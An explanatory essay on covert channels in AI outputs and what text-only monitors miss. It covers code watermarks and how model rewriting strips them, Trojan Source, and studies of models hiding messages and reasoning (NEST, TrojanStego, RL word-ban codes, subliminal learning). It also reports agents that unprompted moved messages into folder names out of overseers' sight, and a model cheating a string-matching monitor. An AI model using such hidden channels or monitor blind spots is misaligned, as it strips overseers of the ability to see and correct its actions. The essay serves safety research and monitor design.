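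The models differed most clearly in data flow, or how values pass from one part of a program to another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical similarity in data flow was 0.40 for two programs by the same model and 0.19 for two by different models. Other habits are easier to see, and in examples from *Code Fingerprints* (2026), Claude tended to write explicit chains of conditions, Qwen tended to use ready-made operations such as `sum`, and GPT used distinctive variable names like `next_num`.

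The classifier's training data probably included other solutions to the test tasks by the same models, which would make the test easier. However, when Tihanyi and colleagues tried a similar classifier on 500 programs for new tasks, accuracy dropped by only one or two points. A more serious limitation is that the classifier always picks one of the models it was trained on, so it would misattribute code by a person or a newer model.

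Evidence from working software is weaker. *AgenTag* (2026) examined 33,580 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) by AI coding agents. The agents' descriptions of their changes were almost enough on their own to tell the agents apart, and the code added little. One likely reason is that an edit has to fit the code around it, whereas the JavaScript tasks let each model write a whole program in its own way.

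All of this is a side channel, like the formatting habits that can reveal which model wrote a text.

### Data among equivalent instructions

People have also used equivalent code to hide data. The A86 assembler, an early tool for producing machine code, signed its output by choosing between instructions that do the same thing. *Hydan* (El-Khalil and Keromytis, 2004) describes a more general system that can place any short message in a finished program.

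Adding 50 to a number gives the same result as subtracting −50, and a processor has an instruction for each. If addition stands for 0 and subtraction for 1, every addition or subtraction in a program can carry one bit. A choice among four equivalent instructions carries two bits. Some equivalents have different side effects inside the processor, so Hydan, a tool that hides data in compiled programs, checks the instructions that follow and makes a swap only if it could not affect any of them. The program still does the same job, and its file stays the same size.

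On average, Hydan could hide one bit in every 110 bits of code. A 210-kilobyte program contains about 158 kilobytes of code, enough to hide 11,766 bits, or roughly 250 words of plain text.

Such a message would be easy to detect, because compilers almost always choose the same instruction from each set. Very few ordinary programs subtract −50, for example. El-Khalil and Keromytis calculated how much Hydan could hide while keeping the usual mixture of instructions. Programs from the OpenBSD operating system could hold one bit per 66 kilobytes, so the 158 kilobytes of code would hold about two bits instead of 11,766. Programs from Windows XP, which came from other compilers, had a more varied mixture and could hold one bit per 1.24 kilobytes. The same amount of code would then hold about 127 bits, enough for a short key.

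AI models usually write source code and leave the choice of machine instructions to a compiler, so this channel is available mainly to whoever controls the compiler or to an agent that edits compiled programs.

### Watermarks added while a model writes

A watermark is a hidden mark that helps a developer recognise its model's output. SWEET, a method from 2024, adds one while the model is writing code. Before the model chooses each token, software with a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" tokens and the rest, and makes the green ones a little more likely. Anyone with the key can later count the green tokens in a program. If there are many more than chance would produce, the program probably came from the watermarked model.

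Code is hard to watermark because many tokens have only one correct option, such as the colon that ends the first line of a Python loop. SWEET, a watermarking method, therefore marks only tokens where the model has a real choice. Even so, when Zhang and colleagues compared four watermarks, programs marked by SWEET passed their tests less often than programs marked by the other three, especially on hard problems.

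Small edits can also weaken the watermark. *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025) reports that deleting the comments made SWEET and a similar method much less effective. Much of the watermark is probably in the comments, because they are ordinary prose, which gives a model far more freedom than code does.

Renaming variables causes a different problem. In many of these methods, the tokens just before each position determine which tokens are green, so after a rename the detector computes the wrong green list wherever the old name would have affected it. *SynMark* (2026) tries to avoid this by tying the mark to the meaning of the surrounding code instead of its exact tokens. According to the paper, pushing the model harder towards green tokens would not solve the problem and could break the code.

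### Watermarks added to finished code

SrcMarker, another older method, encodes a few bits in a completed program by changing its names and syntax. Several newer methods work this way, including RoCoMark, which Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026.

To use RoCoMark, the owner of the code picks a four-bit message such as 0011. One neural network represents the program as a list of numbers, and another does the same for the message. The system uses both lists to select new variable names and syntax changes from those valid for that program. Conventional software then applies them to the syntax tree and writes out the new code. In the seven-line example, RoCoMark renamed the list `arr` to `ENDPOINTS`, put the other variable names in capitals and turned the `for` loop into a `while` loop.

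To check a program later, a decoder network estimates each of the four bits, and the owner counts how many match the message. If *k* bits match, the score is

(*k* − 2) / 1,

because random bits would match two times out of four on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The owner needs a score of at least 1.645 to report a watermark. Three matches score 1 and four score 2, so all four bits must be right. A program without a watermark would pass by luck about once in 16 tries, or 6% of the time, which is a high rate of false readings for anyone checking thousands of files.

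More than 99.7% of the marked programs still passed their tests. The decoder recovered 97.4% of the bits from marked code that nobody had since altered. With longer messages of eight bits, enough to tell 256 owners apart, accuracy fell to 91.2%, compared with 78.4% for SrcMarker. If RoCoMark's errors were independent, it would get all eight bits right only about 48% of the time (0.912⁸).

These marks are in the names and the syntax tree, so a formatter should leave them intact. But they aren't very well hidden, because a person who found a list of numbers called `ENDPOINTS` might well wonder why it had that name.

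Zhang and colleagues measured how renaming variables affects detection using AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random marked program above a random unmarked one. A score of 50% is no better than guessing. RoCoMark scored about 97% on unaltered code and about 90% after an attacker had renamed half the variables. The scores of SrcMarker and a newer method, RoSeMary, fell considerably more.

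Detection gets much worse when another AI model rewrites the whole program. Across five such models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, RoCoMark's average AUROC was 74.2%. When MiMo-V2.5-Pro did the rewriting, RoCoMark found 46.4% of the marked programs and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the unmarked ones. RoSeMary found 40.6% of the marked programs and SrcMarker 36.2%. If 100 out of 1,000 programs were marked and all 100 had been rewritten this way, RoCoMark would flag about 46 of them and about 42 of the 900 others, so almost half of its alarms would be false.

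DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrote three versions of the seven-line function, each carrying the message 0011. Afterwards the SrcMarker decoder read 1011 and the RoSeMary decoder read 0101, while RoCoMark's still read 0011. DeepSeek had turned the `for` loops in the SrcMarker and RoSeMary versions into `while` loops. RoCoMark's version already had a `while` loop, so its mark may have survived because DeepSeek tends to produce that kind of loop.

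Watermarks in code are likely to become harder to preserve as rewriting models improve. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) found that strong models choose new names, operators and structure throughout when they rewrite a program. Its watermark survived in 32.8% of the programs that the much older GPT-3.5-turbo rewrote, but largely because that model kept some of the original names. A watermark can therefore help to trace code that people copy or lightly edit, but its absence is weak evidence of where a program came from.

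The same fragility makes rewriting useful against coded messages. If a system trained to withstand rewriting loses more than half of its four-bit marks, a message that depends on every name and loop staying the same is unlikely to survive more often. But rewriting can introduce errors, so somebody would have to test the program again.

### Code that looks different to the compiler

In 2021 Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge disclosed a way to write source code that looks like one program to a reviewer but compiles as another. The method, described in *Trojan Source*, uses invisible Unicode characters that control the direction of text, which exist so that Hebrew or Arabic can appear in the same line as English.

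Direction characters change the order in which text appears on screen, but compilers generally read the text in the order the file stores it. Most programming languages accept any character inside a comment or quoted text, so an attacker can place direction characters there to make part of a comment look like working code, or working code look like part of a comment.

In one example, a Python program appears on screen to subtract 50 from Alice's bank balance of 100, but the balance is still 100 after it runs. A return statement that looks like part of a comment makes the function exit before the subtraction. This differs from a hidden message because the program's behaviour does not match what the reviewer approved.

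The technique worked in all twelve languages that Boucher and Anderson tested, including C, Java, JavaScript and Python. GitHub, the largest host of shared code, searched more than a billion saved changes on their behalf and found 7,444 with suspicious direction characters. Of these, 98.8% were false alarms, many probably caused by software that inserts such characters haphazardly. The rest used related tricks, for example to make JavaScript harder to read, which isn't necessarily malicious.

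Before publishing, the researchers gave 19 companies and organisations 99 days' notice, and nine of them promised a fix. GitHub now displays a warning banner, and the editor Visual Studio Code makes the characters visible by default. The Rust compiler treats them as an error, and the GCC compiler warns about them. The LLVM project added a check to a separate tool but not to its compiler, because it was concerned about speed. The Java team replied that this was a problem for editors, not for the language.

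Boucher and Anderson prefer compilers to do the checking, since that protects people whatever editor they use. They suggest rejecting only direction characters that have no matching end marker, which would still allow comments in Hebrew and Arabic. A formatter can't replace this check because it generally doesn't change the contents of comments and quoted text.

The problem now extends to AI agents that ask a person for permission before they act. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) warns that the person could approve a different command from the one shown on the screen. A language model that receives the file's characters gets them in the stored order, as the compiler does, so it may be able to detect the difference. A model that receives a screenshot gets the same misleading text as the person.

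## Whether models hide signals when asked, when trained to, and unprompted

Claude Fable 5.1 hid messages in its drawings because researchers asked it to, so its success is a poor guide to whether it would do so unprompted. An attacker can also train a model to hide messages, and a developer can do so by accident. People often cite a result of one kind as if it were another, so it helps to check first whether the model was asked to hide something, trained to, or neither.

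A model can hide a message or its reasoning. It hides a message when it encodes something it already knows, such as a number, in its text. Steganographic reasoning is harder because the model must work through a problem in encoded steps, disguised as text about something else, and use each hidden result to reach the next. Such reasoning would defeat the many safety checks that rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes before its answer.

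### Hiding on request

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) reviews research up to 2025, which found that models could pass only short hidden messages. In 2024, GPT-4 transmitted a secret in at most 26% of attempts. Karpov and three co-authors later got models to pass messages of up to 32 bits, enough for six letters, but the models had to coordinate beforehand.

*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, by Zolkowski and colleagues (2025), also reported a first hint of hidden reasoning. GPT-4.5 had to track a direction through 3 to 12 changes while writing about another topic. It was right 72.1% of the time without hidden notes and about 75.5% when told to keep notes in the first letters or word counts of its sentences.

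That hint has not held up well. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) repeated the test, using seven models of similar ability because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. The instructions for keeping hidden notes also explained the task a second time, which the plain instructions did not. Adding that explanation to the plain version raised accuracy by 3.6 to 8.3 points in six of the seven models. Two models still did a few points better with the first-letter method, but when the researchers decoded the first letters, the notes were right no more often than chance, so they can't have caused the improvement.

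*NEST* tests messages and reasoning separately. For messages, Karpov gave 34 models a regular sequence of numbers, such as 12, 15, 18, 21, and an everyday question, like when to drink coffee. Each digit had its own letter, and the model had to answer the question in sentences whose first letters spelled out the digits. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, getting the whole sequence right 54% of the time with four digits, 54% with eight, and never with sixteen. Four correct digits would occur by chance about once in 100,000 tries.

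When the eight digits were eight separate numbers, so that the model didn't have to keep track of two- or three-digit ones, Opus 4.5 made no mistakes. Eight sentences with ten possible letters each have a capacity of

8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27 bits,

slightly more than Genius's apostrophes, although a regular sequence uses only part of it. A monitoring model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the answers without being told about the method. It missed about 99% of Opus 4.5's single-digit messages.

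The reasoning test used five models from the Claude and GPT-5.4 families. Each had to solve an arithmetic problem, an equation or a maze in the first letters of its sentences while openly answering an unrelated question. Karpov chose problems that each model could solve with visible working but not without it.

An attempt counted as a success only if the hidden answer was right and the monitor missed it. The model also had to fail the same problem both when it answered immediately and when it wrote 400 full stops first. A model does some calculation for every token it produces, whatever the token is, so if the full stops are enough to solve the problem, the model didn't need the hidden notes.

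With visible working, the models solved at least 92% of the problems in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and task. With hidden working, they never solved more than 11% and usually solved none. Karpov also compared hidden working directly with the full stops. Of the problems that the models solved with only one of these two methods, they solved 211 with the full stops and 25 with hidden working. So a model that can write a known sequence into its sentences while discussing coffee can't necessarily use those sentences to work through a problem.

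### Formatting, and a task full of arbitrary choices

Codes based on first letters depend partly on wording, but *NEST* also tested two purely structural methods, single or double spaces between words and zero-width characters. Karpov dropped both because every model did badly at sending even a known number with them. Schulz and colleagues had more success with codes made of capital letters, markdown, spaces and line breaks, which they tested on eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Several combinations of model and code carried a known message accurately without raising a monitoring model's suspicion.

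The difference probably comes from the set-up. Karpov's models had to convert each decimal digit into four bits before choosing the spaces, while Schulz and colleagues gave their models worked examples and asked for only one or two sentences.

Their models still failed at hidden reasoning. In one task, the model had to follow a ball under five shuffled cups through ten moves and encode its position after each move. The first few positions were correct and the rest were guesses. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out the first few moves internally and then wrote down the results, which would make those positions a message rather than part of the reasoning.

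The researchers suspect that models struggle because they have to do so much at once. For each new piece of text, a model must read its last hidden note, update it and encode the result, while still writing sensibly about something else. Models can easily do any one of these steps but seldom manage all of them together. The experiments did not test this explanation directly.

One result, from the knapsack task, does support it. The model tries several ways to pack a bag, and it doesn't matter which ones it tries, so putting an item in or leaving it out can stand for a bit without interfering with the visible work. GPT-5.5 tracked a two-way switch through 24 steps this way, with every hidden note correct. Its final answer was right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without notes. The other eight models lost track, most of them within the first few steps.

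So at least one frontier model can hide its reasoning when someone explains the encoding scheme and the carrier involves many arbitrary choices. The stars in a drawn sky and the order of functions in a program are similarly arbitrary, though nobody appears to have tested whether models can hide reasoning in either.

Tests that rely on asking have another weakness, which is that a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have complied. Claude models often refused Schulz and colleagues' requests, and Claude Opus 4.7 returned empty answers in Karpov's first trial. In 6 of 644 trials, GPT-5.2 declined to hide anything and then partly did so. Shiromani's *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*, which appeared on 4 December 2026, takes another approach. It sets out to determine whether a model can reason steganographically by looking at transfer, the way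 that training on one task changes performance on another.

### A model trained to leak

In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) built a language model that leaks its users' data, much like the program in Lampson's confinement problem. In their scenario, an attacker publishes a free model that summarises documents or drafts e-mails. The model has also learned to encode confidential text from its prompt in its answers. The attacker needs only answers that the victim sends or publishes, not access to the victim's computer.

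Researchers trained versions of three small open models to hide a four-letter secret in their choice of tokens. The model's vocabulary is split into two groups, and each token carries one bit, depending on its group. Standard text encoding uses eight bits per letter, so the secret fits into the first 32 tokens. But there are only 456,976 combinations of four lowercase letters, so the secret contains less than 19 bits of information.

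The best version, based on Llama 8B, delivered the whole secret 87.4% of the time when the secrets were new but the prompts were familiar from training. With new prompts, this fell to 56.1%. An attacker can do better by comparing several answers. For the version based on Ministral 8B, taking the majority over three answers raised the rate from 78% to 97%. The secret was also easy to find in these tests, because it was labeled and came at the start of the prompt. Surrounding it with longer text cut the share of bits the Llama version got right from 99% to 79%, and at that rate a complete 32-bit secret would rarely get through.

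According to the paper's abstract, the models can evade human detection, but in the experiment behind this claim, annotators who saw one answer at a time caught 63% of those from the altered Llama and wrongly flagged 3% of the normal ones. When they saw a normal and an altered answer side by side, they picked the altered one 91% of the time. They could recognize altered answers by odd spellings and capital letters, which appeared because the right token was sometimes in the wrong group. However, the annotators knew that some answers came from an altered model, and an ordinary user would more likely blame a misspelling on a mediocre model.

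The altered models also got worse at other tasks. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, those based on Ministral and Qwen lost about 50 points or more. Further training on about 1,500 ordinary examples weakened the leak, cutting the share of correct bits from 96% to 65%, and no secret came through in full.

*TrojanStego* is evidence about what an attacker can do to a model, and the altered model does not need a goal of its own to hide the signal. The signal is in the choice of words, so a text-only monitor receives all of it but lacks the rule for decoding it.

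### Codes that appear when training penalises words

Developers can produce a code without wanting one. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, by Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025), describes three experiments with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training strengthens those that score well. The score was, in essence,

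reward = task score − penalty for forbidden strings.

A simple program searched the chain of thought for the forbidden strings. Nobody asked the model to hide anything, but if it needed a forbidden word to get the answer right, it could get the best score by using any substitute that was not on the list.

Researchers banned a small Qwen model from using the asterisk in a multiplication task, and it switched to "times". When they banned that and several other terms, it switched to a raised dot. When they banned about 70 symbols and synonyms, it used a Unicode character missing from the list that looks like an asterisk, much as the Cyrillic "а" looks like the Latin "a". A person reading the working would see an ordinary multiplication sign.

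In a second task, the model had to track a coin through a series of flips without writing "heads" or "tails". In the successful run, it wrote R and L instead. To test whether it relied on these letters, the researchers began its reasoning for it with a fixed letter, whatever the coin had done. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%. A fixed letter is right for about half of all coins, so this is close to the accuracy expected if the model relied on the letter. Beginning the reasoning without a letter made no difference to accuracy.

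In a third task, about characters in stories, a larger model learned to avoid the characters' names. It also replaced names it had never seen in training, so it had learned a general habit, not just a list of substitutes.

Only one of the three final coin-flip runs succeeded within the six-hour limit. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, which covers some of the same experiments, describes the result as difficult to achieve. The model often failed to discover a code, or it found some other way to cheat the monitor.

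Skaf and colleagues call the coin code steganographic because the string-matching program misses it and the model needs it, but Karpov calls it ciphered reasoning because a reader can see the symbols and ask what they mean. Anyone who knows the task could soon guess that R and L are the two sides of a coin, so the gap between readers with and without the key, which Anwar and colleagues call a steganographic gap, would be small. The experiment is still a warning to developers that banning words can remove the evidence of a behaviour without stopping it.

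### Training models to reason in disguise

Schulz and colleagues applied the same kind of training to the stronger form, where the text must look like an innocent answer to another question. They gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B a code made of markdown and rewarded it for accurate hidden notes. It learned to send known messages within about a hundred steps. For hidden reasoning, its notes were only 69% accurate after 760 steps, in a task where guessing scores 50%.

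Fully worked examples helped, but the models that learned hidden reasoning needed between 2.4 and 20 times as much training for it as for messaging. The same Qwen model, for example, needed 500 steps to learn to hide a known sequence and 10,200 to learn to hide a running sum. Several models never learned hidden reasoning, some of them even with ten times the training.

The knapsack task was again the exception, and Qwen learned to reason in its packings within about 20 steps. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, learned to do so even when the researchers rewarded only the final answer and not the use of the code, which they had described in the prompt. After 30 steps, its final answers were all correct.

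The researchers tested whether the trained models used their notes by changing one note and checking whether later notes reflected the change. In the two knapsack runs, 84% and 71% of the later notes followed from the false value. If a model had been computing the sum internally without using its notes, its later notes would have returned to the true value.

### Subliminal learning

A trait can also pass between models through seemingly unrelated data, an effect that Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in July 2025. They made a model favour owls and had it write long lists of numbers. They then removed anything that was not a number and trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

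The first model does not appear to have used a decodable rule to hide the word "owl" in the numbers. Any capable model that has the decoding rule should be able to read a coded message, whatever base it comes from. But the effect generally disappeared when the second model came from a different base, and showing the numbers to a model in its prompt did not produce the effect either.

The explanation lies in how models learn. Suppose that both models start with the same weights, and that the fondness for owls changes the first model's weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs then change by roughly *J*Δ, where *J* lists how much each output depends on each weight. Training the second model to imitate those outputs moves its weights by about *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *η* is the size of the training step. To see whether this movement points towards the first model, multiply it by Δ:

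Δᵀ(*ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ) = *η*‖*J*Δ‖².

A small step of training the second model to imitate the first moves it towards the first or leaves it where it was, even if the outputs are only numbers. This is because the movement towards the first model is proportional to a square, which is never negative. The argument applies only if both models have the same starting point, because otherwise their outputs differ for many reasons besides the first model's preference for owls.

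Subliminal learning is closer to a side channel than to a message, because nobody chose the numbers to convey anything and the second model does not decode them. It is therefore not evidence that models send each other secret messages. It is still a problem for developers who train one model on another's output, since deleting every mention of a trait may not stop it from spreading.

### When nobody asked

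The clearest unprompted case comes from OpenAI's account of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. After losing an earlier channel, the agents put messages in folder names. They did this without being told to, unlike the agents that OpenAI later assigned to test its containment.

A directory's name is a structural choice, because the files inside stay the same whatever it is called. A monitor that read only the files would miss the message unless it also listed the directories. If the names were readable, this was a covert channel but not steganography. It also doesn't establish that the agents meant to conceal anything. Agents that lose one place to write information they find useful to share may simply move to another place that others can read.

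The directory names are a firmer example than the encoded images that Dellinger mentioned, because OpenAI itself reported them.

On 2 December 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told the news site Axios that AI systems had, in several cases, passed information to each other in a way that resembled Morse code. IT之家's *微软苏莱曼：已发现多个AI“对暗号”案例* (2026) summarises the interview in Chinese. PlayGround.ru's *Глава Microsoft AI заявил, что ИИ общались азбукой Морзе во время тестов*, in Russian, adds that the exchanges took place in tests and that Suleyman insisted AI is not dangerous.

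Judging such a claim requires the systems' instructions, the exchanges, and a decoding rule that works on more than one exchange. Neither summary of the interview includes any of these. The instructions matter most because they would show whether the models were asked to hide signals. GPT-6 Astra put Morse code in its drawings when researchers told it to hide a message, and if Suleyman had a similar test in mind, his cases show what models do on request. The decoding rule matters too, because people can easily read Morse code into patterns where none was intended.

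Some evidence points the other way. Karpov describes two studies, from 2023 and 2025, that looked for hidden notes by rewording models' reasoning. If a model depended on a code in its exact phrasing, rewording should have made its answers worse or changed what another model learned from the reasoning. Neither study found signs of a code, but both involved models that are now old, so this is weak evidence about current ones. Schulz and colleagues, writing in September 2026, knew of no model in public use that reasons steganographically.

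### A growing risk or a set of demonstrations

Some evidence supports the view that the risk is growing. In Karpov's counting test, average accuracy rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 45% for Opus 4.1 and 55% for Opus 4.5. Newer GPT-5 models scored below GPT-4.1, but they refused more often, and an attacker may be able to undo the safety training behind those refusals. In the knapsack experiments, too, the more capable models succeeded where others failed. Schulz and colleagues point out that the records of AI agents' work are full of arbitrary choices, such as variable names, and advise monitors to pay special attention to these choices.

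Sceptics can reply that in nearly all of these experiments somebody asked for a hidden signal, supplied the code or rewarded its use. Frontier reasoning models also seem to have little control over their chains of thought, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026). A model that can't reliably shape its chain of thought when told to would find it hard to disguise that reasoning. Schulz and colleagues deliberately avoided this obstacle by testing the visible answer, so their successes may overstate what a model could do in its chain of thought.

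The sceptics currently have the better case on hidden reasoning. Models managed it easily in only one setting, which was designed to make it easy, and planning something harmful would take far more reasoning than keeping track of a switch. But models can already send short hidden messages past a capable monitor, and agents may need only a few bits to coordinate. The July incident suggests that agents will use an unwatched channel when a task gives them a reason to communicate, even if nobody mentions hiding.

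How often that happens is still largely unmeasured. A useful experiment would give agents a reason to share information and several places to put it, say nothing about concealment, and count how many use a place that their overseers don't normally read. It would also need a comparison group of agents with no reason to communicate, since odd names and spacing can appear by accident. The strongest training experiments haven't been done either. Schulz and colleagues had the resources for reinforcement learning only on small and medium-sized models, and they want safety teams at the leading laboratories to try it on their own models.

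## What a monitor that reads only text can miss

Overseers can check an artifact every day without watching every channel in it. Programs often convert a web page, a drawing or a spoken answer to plain text before a monitor receives it, because text is easy to store, search and compare. Each conversion discards some of the structure.

### From the artifact to the extracted text

Suppose an agent produces a web page with a chart and an illustration, along with a spoken summary. A program extracts the page's text by deleting the HTML tags, which set the headings, colours and columns. A red warning at the top and a grey footnote at the bottom then become two sentences that look the same.

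The illustration may go to a program that recognises printed letters. If the picture is Fable's night sky, there are no letters, so the program returns nothing. A captioning model might return "a moonlit lake with mountains and a starry sky", which would be equally accurate if the stars spelled a different sentence, or none. For the chart, the letter-recognition program might return "Supplier A 52, Supplier B 50", and perhaps the 49 at the foot of the axis, but not the heights of the bars.

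A speech recogniser transcribes the words of the spoken summary but not their stress, and it often adds its own punctuation and leaves out hesitations. If the agent also streamed a written answer, the saved log normally contains the finished text but not when each piece arrived.

Extraction can also add words that no reader saw. White letters on a white background are invisible on the page but look like any other letters in the extracted text, so the monitor and the reader can receive different messages from the same page.

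### A limit that applies to every monitor

Information theory, the mathematics of communication, sets a limit on what a monitor can learn from extracted text. Let *M* be the message, *X* the artifact, and *T*(*X*) what the monitor receives after extraction. The mutual information *I*(*M*; *X*) is the average number of bits by which seeing the artifact reduces a reader's uncertainty about the message.

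Margaret Thatcher allegedly used word spacing to trace leaks, according to Scientific American. If a letter is equally likely to have come from any of 32 ministers, the uncertainty is five bits. If the spacing identifies the minister, the page removes all five bits, so *I*(*M*; *X*) = 5.

The data-processing inequality states that

*I*(*M*; *T*(*X*)) ≤ *I*(*M*; *X*).

In words, the extracted view can't reveal more about the message than the artifact does. The proof is short. Anyone who has the artifact could produce the view from it, so having both is no better than having the artifact alone:

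*I*(*M*; *X*, *T*(*X*)) = *I*(*M*; *X*).

The same total is also the information in the view plus whatever the artifact adds for somebody who already has the view:

*I*(*M*; *X*, *T*(*X*)) = *I*(*M*; *T*(*X*)) + *I*(*M*; *X* | *T*(*X*)).

The last term can't be negative, which proves the inequality. It also equals the amount of information that extraction destroys. If a newspaper prints the leaked letter in its own type, the words are the same whichever minister leaked it, so the printed version contains no information about the source and the last term is the full five bits.

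If two artifacts produce the same extracted text, a monitor that reads only that text has to treat them alike. Suppose two charts show the same bars, but one has an axis that starts at zero and the other has an axis that starts at 49. If a program extracts only the names and values of the bars, the monitor will either approve both charts or reject both. If half of the charts are honest, it will be right half the time. A more capable model won't do better, because it will receive the same text for both charts.

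A clean result from a monitor that reads only extracted text is no evidence about a channel that extraction removes. If the monitor is equally likely to approve a drawing with or without a message, its approval does not change the odds that the drawing contains one.

Extraction may also remove only part of a message. Suppose a caption includes whether each of the 40 stars is in the upper or lower half of the scale. The monitor could then determine whether each character was in the group from space to M or the group from N to Z. The caption would preserve at most one bit per star, or 40 of the about 190 bits in the exact positions. The monitor could only estimate the rest from patterns in English.

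The inequality applies only to what a monitor learns from the view. A monitor that also reads the agent's commands or written reasoning has another source of evidence. Even a monitor that has the complete file can't work out the message if the sender scrambled it with a random key that the monitor doesn't have, that is as long as the message, and that is never reused.

### What each view preserves

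The table compares four views of an artifact: the extracted words (including captions and ordinary transcripts), the source (the file or script that the model wrote), the rendered image (a screenshot), and the recording (sound or video of the artifact as the user heard or saw it). A channel survives in a view if different choices by the sender still look or sound different there.

| Channel | Extracted words | Source | Rendered image | Recording |
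|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing in a document | Mostly lost | Survives | Visible gaps survive, but not spaces at the ends of lines | Same as the image |
| Positions in a drawing | Lost | Survives | Survives if the image is sharp enough | Same as the image |
| Stress in speech | Lost unless the transcriber marks it | Survives only if the script marks it | Lost | Survives |
| Order of functions in code | Survives if the monitor gets the whole file | Survives | Survives if the whole file is visible | Same as the image |
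| Timing of delivery | Lost | Lost | Lost | Survives if the recording is precise enough |

The source doesn't contain everything a monitor may need to inspect. A speech program may decide which words to stress after the model has written the script, and the timing of an answer depends on computers and networks that the file doesn't describe. A recording covers these cases but misses comments in an SVG file, spaces at the ends of lines and anything else that never appears on the screen. Ordinary video at 30 frames a second also can't separate events much less than 33 milliseconds apart, so finer timing would require a log with a time stamp for each piece of the answer.

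### Having the signal without noticing it

The models that failed to notice the message in Fable's night sky had everything they needed to read it, but the X user who showed them the picture had to resort to what Dellinger calls "pretty leading prompts". Even asking whether a picture contains a message, as Kezin and colleagues did, is a strong hint. A monitor in normal use is more likely to be asked something general, such as whether an illustration contains harmful content, and it can answer that correctly without measuring the stars.

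One user's attempts can't establish how often models miss such messages, and a different prompt might have worked sooner. But it isn't surprising that the models needed help. A reader could take letters from the stars' height, horizontal position, size, brightness or colour, and could read them in, say, four different orders. With 27 possible starting points for the alphabet and ten plausible distances between letters, that makes

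5 × 4 × 27 × 10 = 5,400 rules.

A program could try all of these in seconds. The main obstacle is that an ordinary-looking sky gives nobody a reason to run it. A prompt that mentions the stars gives the reader a reason, and also rules out the trees, the mountains and the ripples on the lake as places to look.

Searching every artifact thoroughly would also take a lot of compute. According to Vals AI, Fable 5.1 took 44 minutes and about 176,000 tokens to solve the 64-number cryptogram. At that rate, searching a million ordinary artifacts would take about 176 billion tokens, nearly all of them used on pictures and documents that contain no message.

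Models sometimes report hidden text unprompted, as Claude Opus 5 did when a user's message contained invisible tag characters. But those characters are out of place in an ordinary message, while stars are expected in a night sky. A monitor that isn't prompted to look for hidden signals will probably be best at catching signals that look like anomalies and worst at catching those made of normal variation.

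### Messages that nobody sent

Telling every monitor to look for hidden messages should reduce these failures, but it also makes false readings more likely, because a monitor that tries enough decoding rules will eventually find a word in any artifact.

There are 26⁴ = 456,976 strings of four letters. Suppose that 2,000 of them are English words. A random string then has a chance of 2,000 / 456,976, or about 1 in 228, of being a word. If a monitor tries 1,000 rules on a picture with no message, and each rule gives one random string, it should expect to find

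1,000 × 2,000 / 456,976 ≈ 4.4 words.

The chance that it finds at least one is nearly 99%. Even 158 rules would give it an even chance.

Leniency makes this much worse. Each four-letter word has 100 neighbours that differ from it by one letter, so a reader who forgives one wrong letter accepts up to 2,000 × 101 = 202,000 strings. Some strings are neighbours of several words, so the true number is lower, but it could still be a large share of all four-letter strings. Such a reader might find a "word" after only a few tries.

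Longer messages are much less likely to appear by accident, because the number of possible strings grows much faster with length than the number of readable ones. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27⁴⁰ strings of 40 characters, or about 1.8 × 10⁵⁷. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that long passages of English contain roughly one bit per letter, since each letter is largely predictable from those before it. Doubling that to two bits per character, to be safe, gives 2⁸⁰ readable strings, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. The chance that a random 40-character string is readable is less than one in 10³³. Even a monitor that tried a billion rules would have less than one chance in 10²⁴ of finding a readable string by accident.

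The same figures give a rough idea of how long a message must be to be convincing. A random character carries log₂(27) ≈ 4.75 bits and readable English at most two, so each extra character makes an accident less likely by a factor of 2^2.75, or nearly seven. After trying a billion rules, a monitor should expect to find about one accidental message of 11 characters. For 15 characters, the expected number falls below 0.001. These figures assume that the monitor accepts only exact spelling and that its rules produce unrelated strings.

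A checker who knows the pattern in advance, as Genius did, needs much less text because they cannot change the rule after seeing the evidence.

### The Bible code

A dispute over whether the Hebrew text of Genesis contains a code shows how much that freedom matters, even when researchers use proper statistics. The supposed code consists of equidistant letter sequences, which a reader finds by taking, for instance, every 50th letter from a starting point.

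Single words in such sequences mean nothing. Genesis has about 78,000 letters. The last letter of a four-letter sequence is three steps after the first, so the step can be anything up to about 26,000. Larger steps leave fewer places to start, and on average about half of the 78,000 letters will do. That makes

78,000 × 26,000 / 2 ≈ 1 billion sequences,

reading forwards only. If the 22 Hebrew letters were equally common, any given four-letter word would appear more than 4,000 times by chance.

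Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg (1994), in *Equidistant Letter Sequences in the Book of Genesis*, therefore tested whether sequences with related meanings appear unusually close together when the text is laid out in rows. They used the names of famous rabbis, who lived long after Genesis was written, and the dates of those rabbis' birth or death. To estimate what chance would produce, they shuffled the dates among the rabbis and measured the distances again. They reported a significance level of 0.00002, which means that chance alone would produce so strong a result about once in 50,000 tries. The referees were baffled, and *Statistical Science* presented the paper to its readers as a "challenging puzzle".

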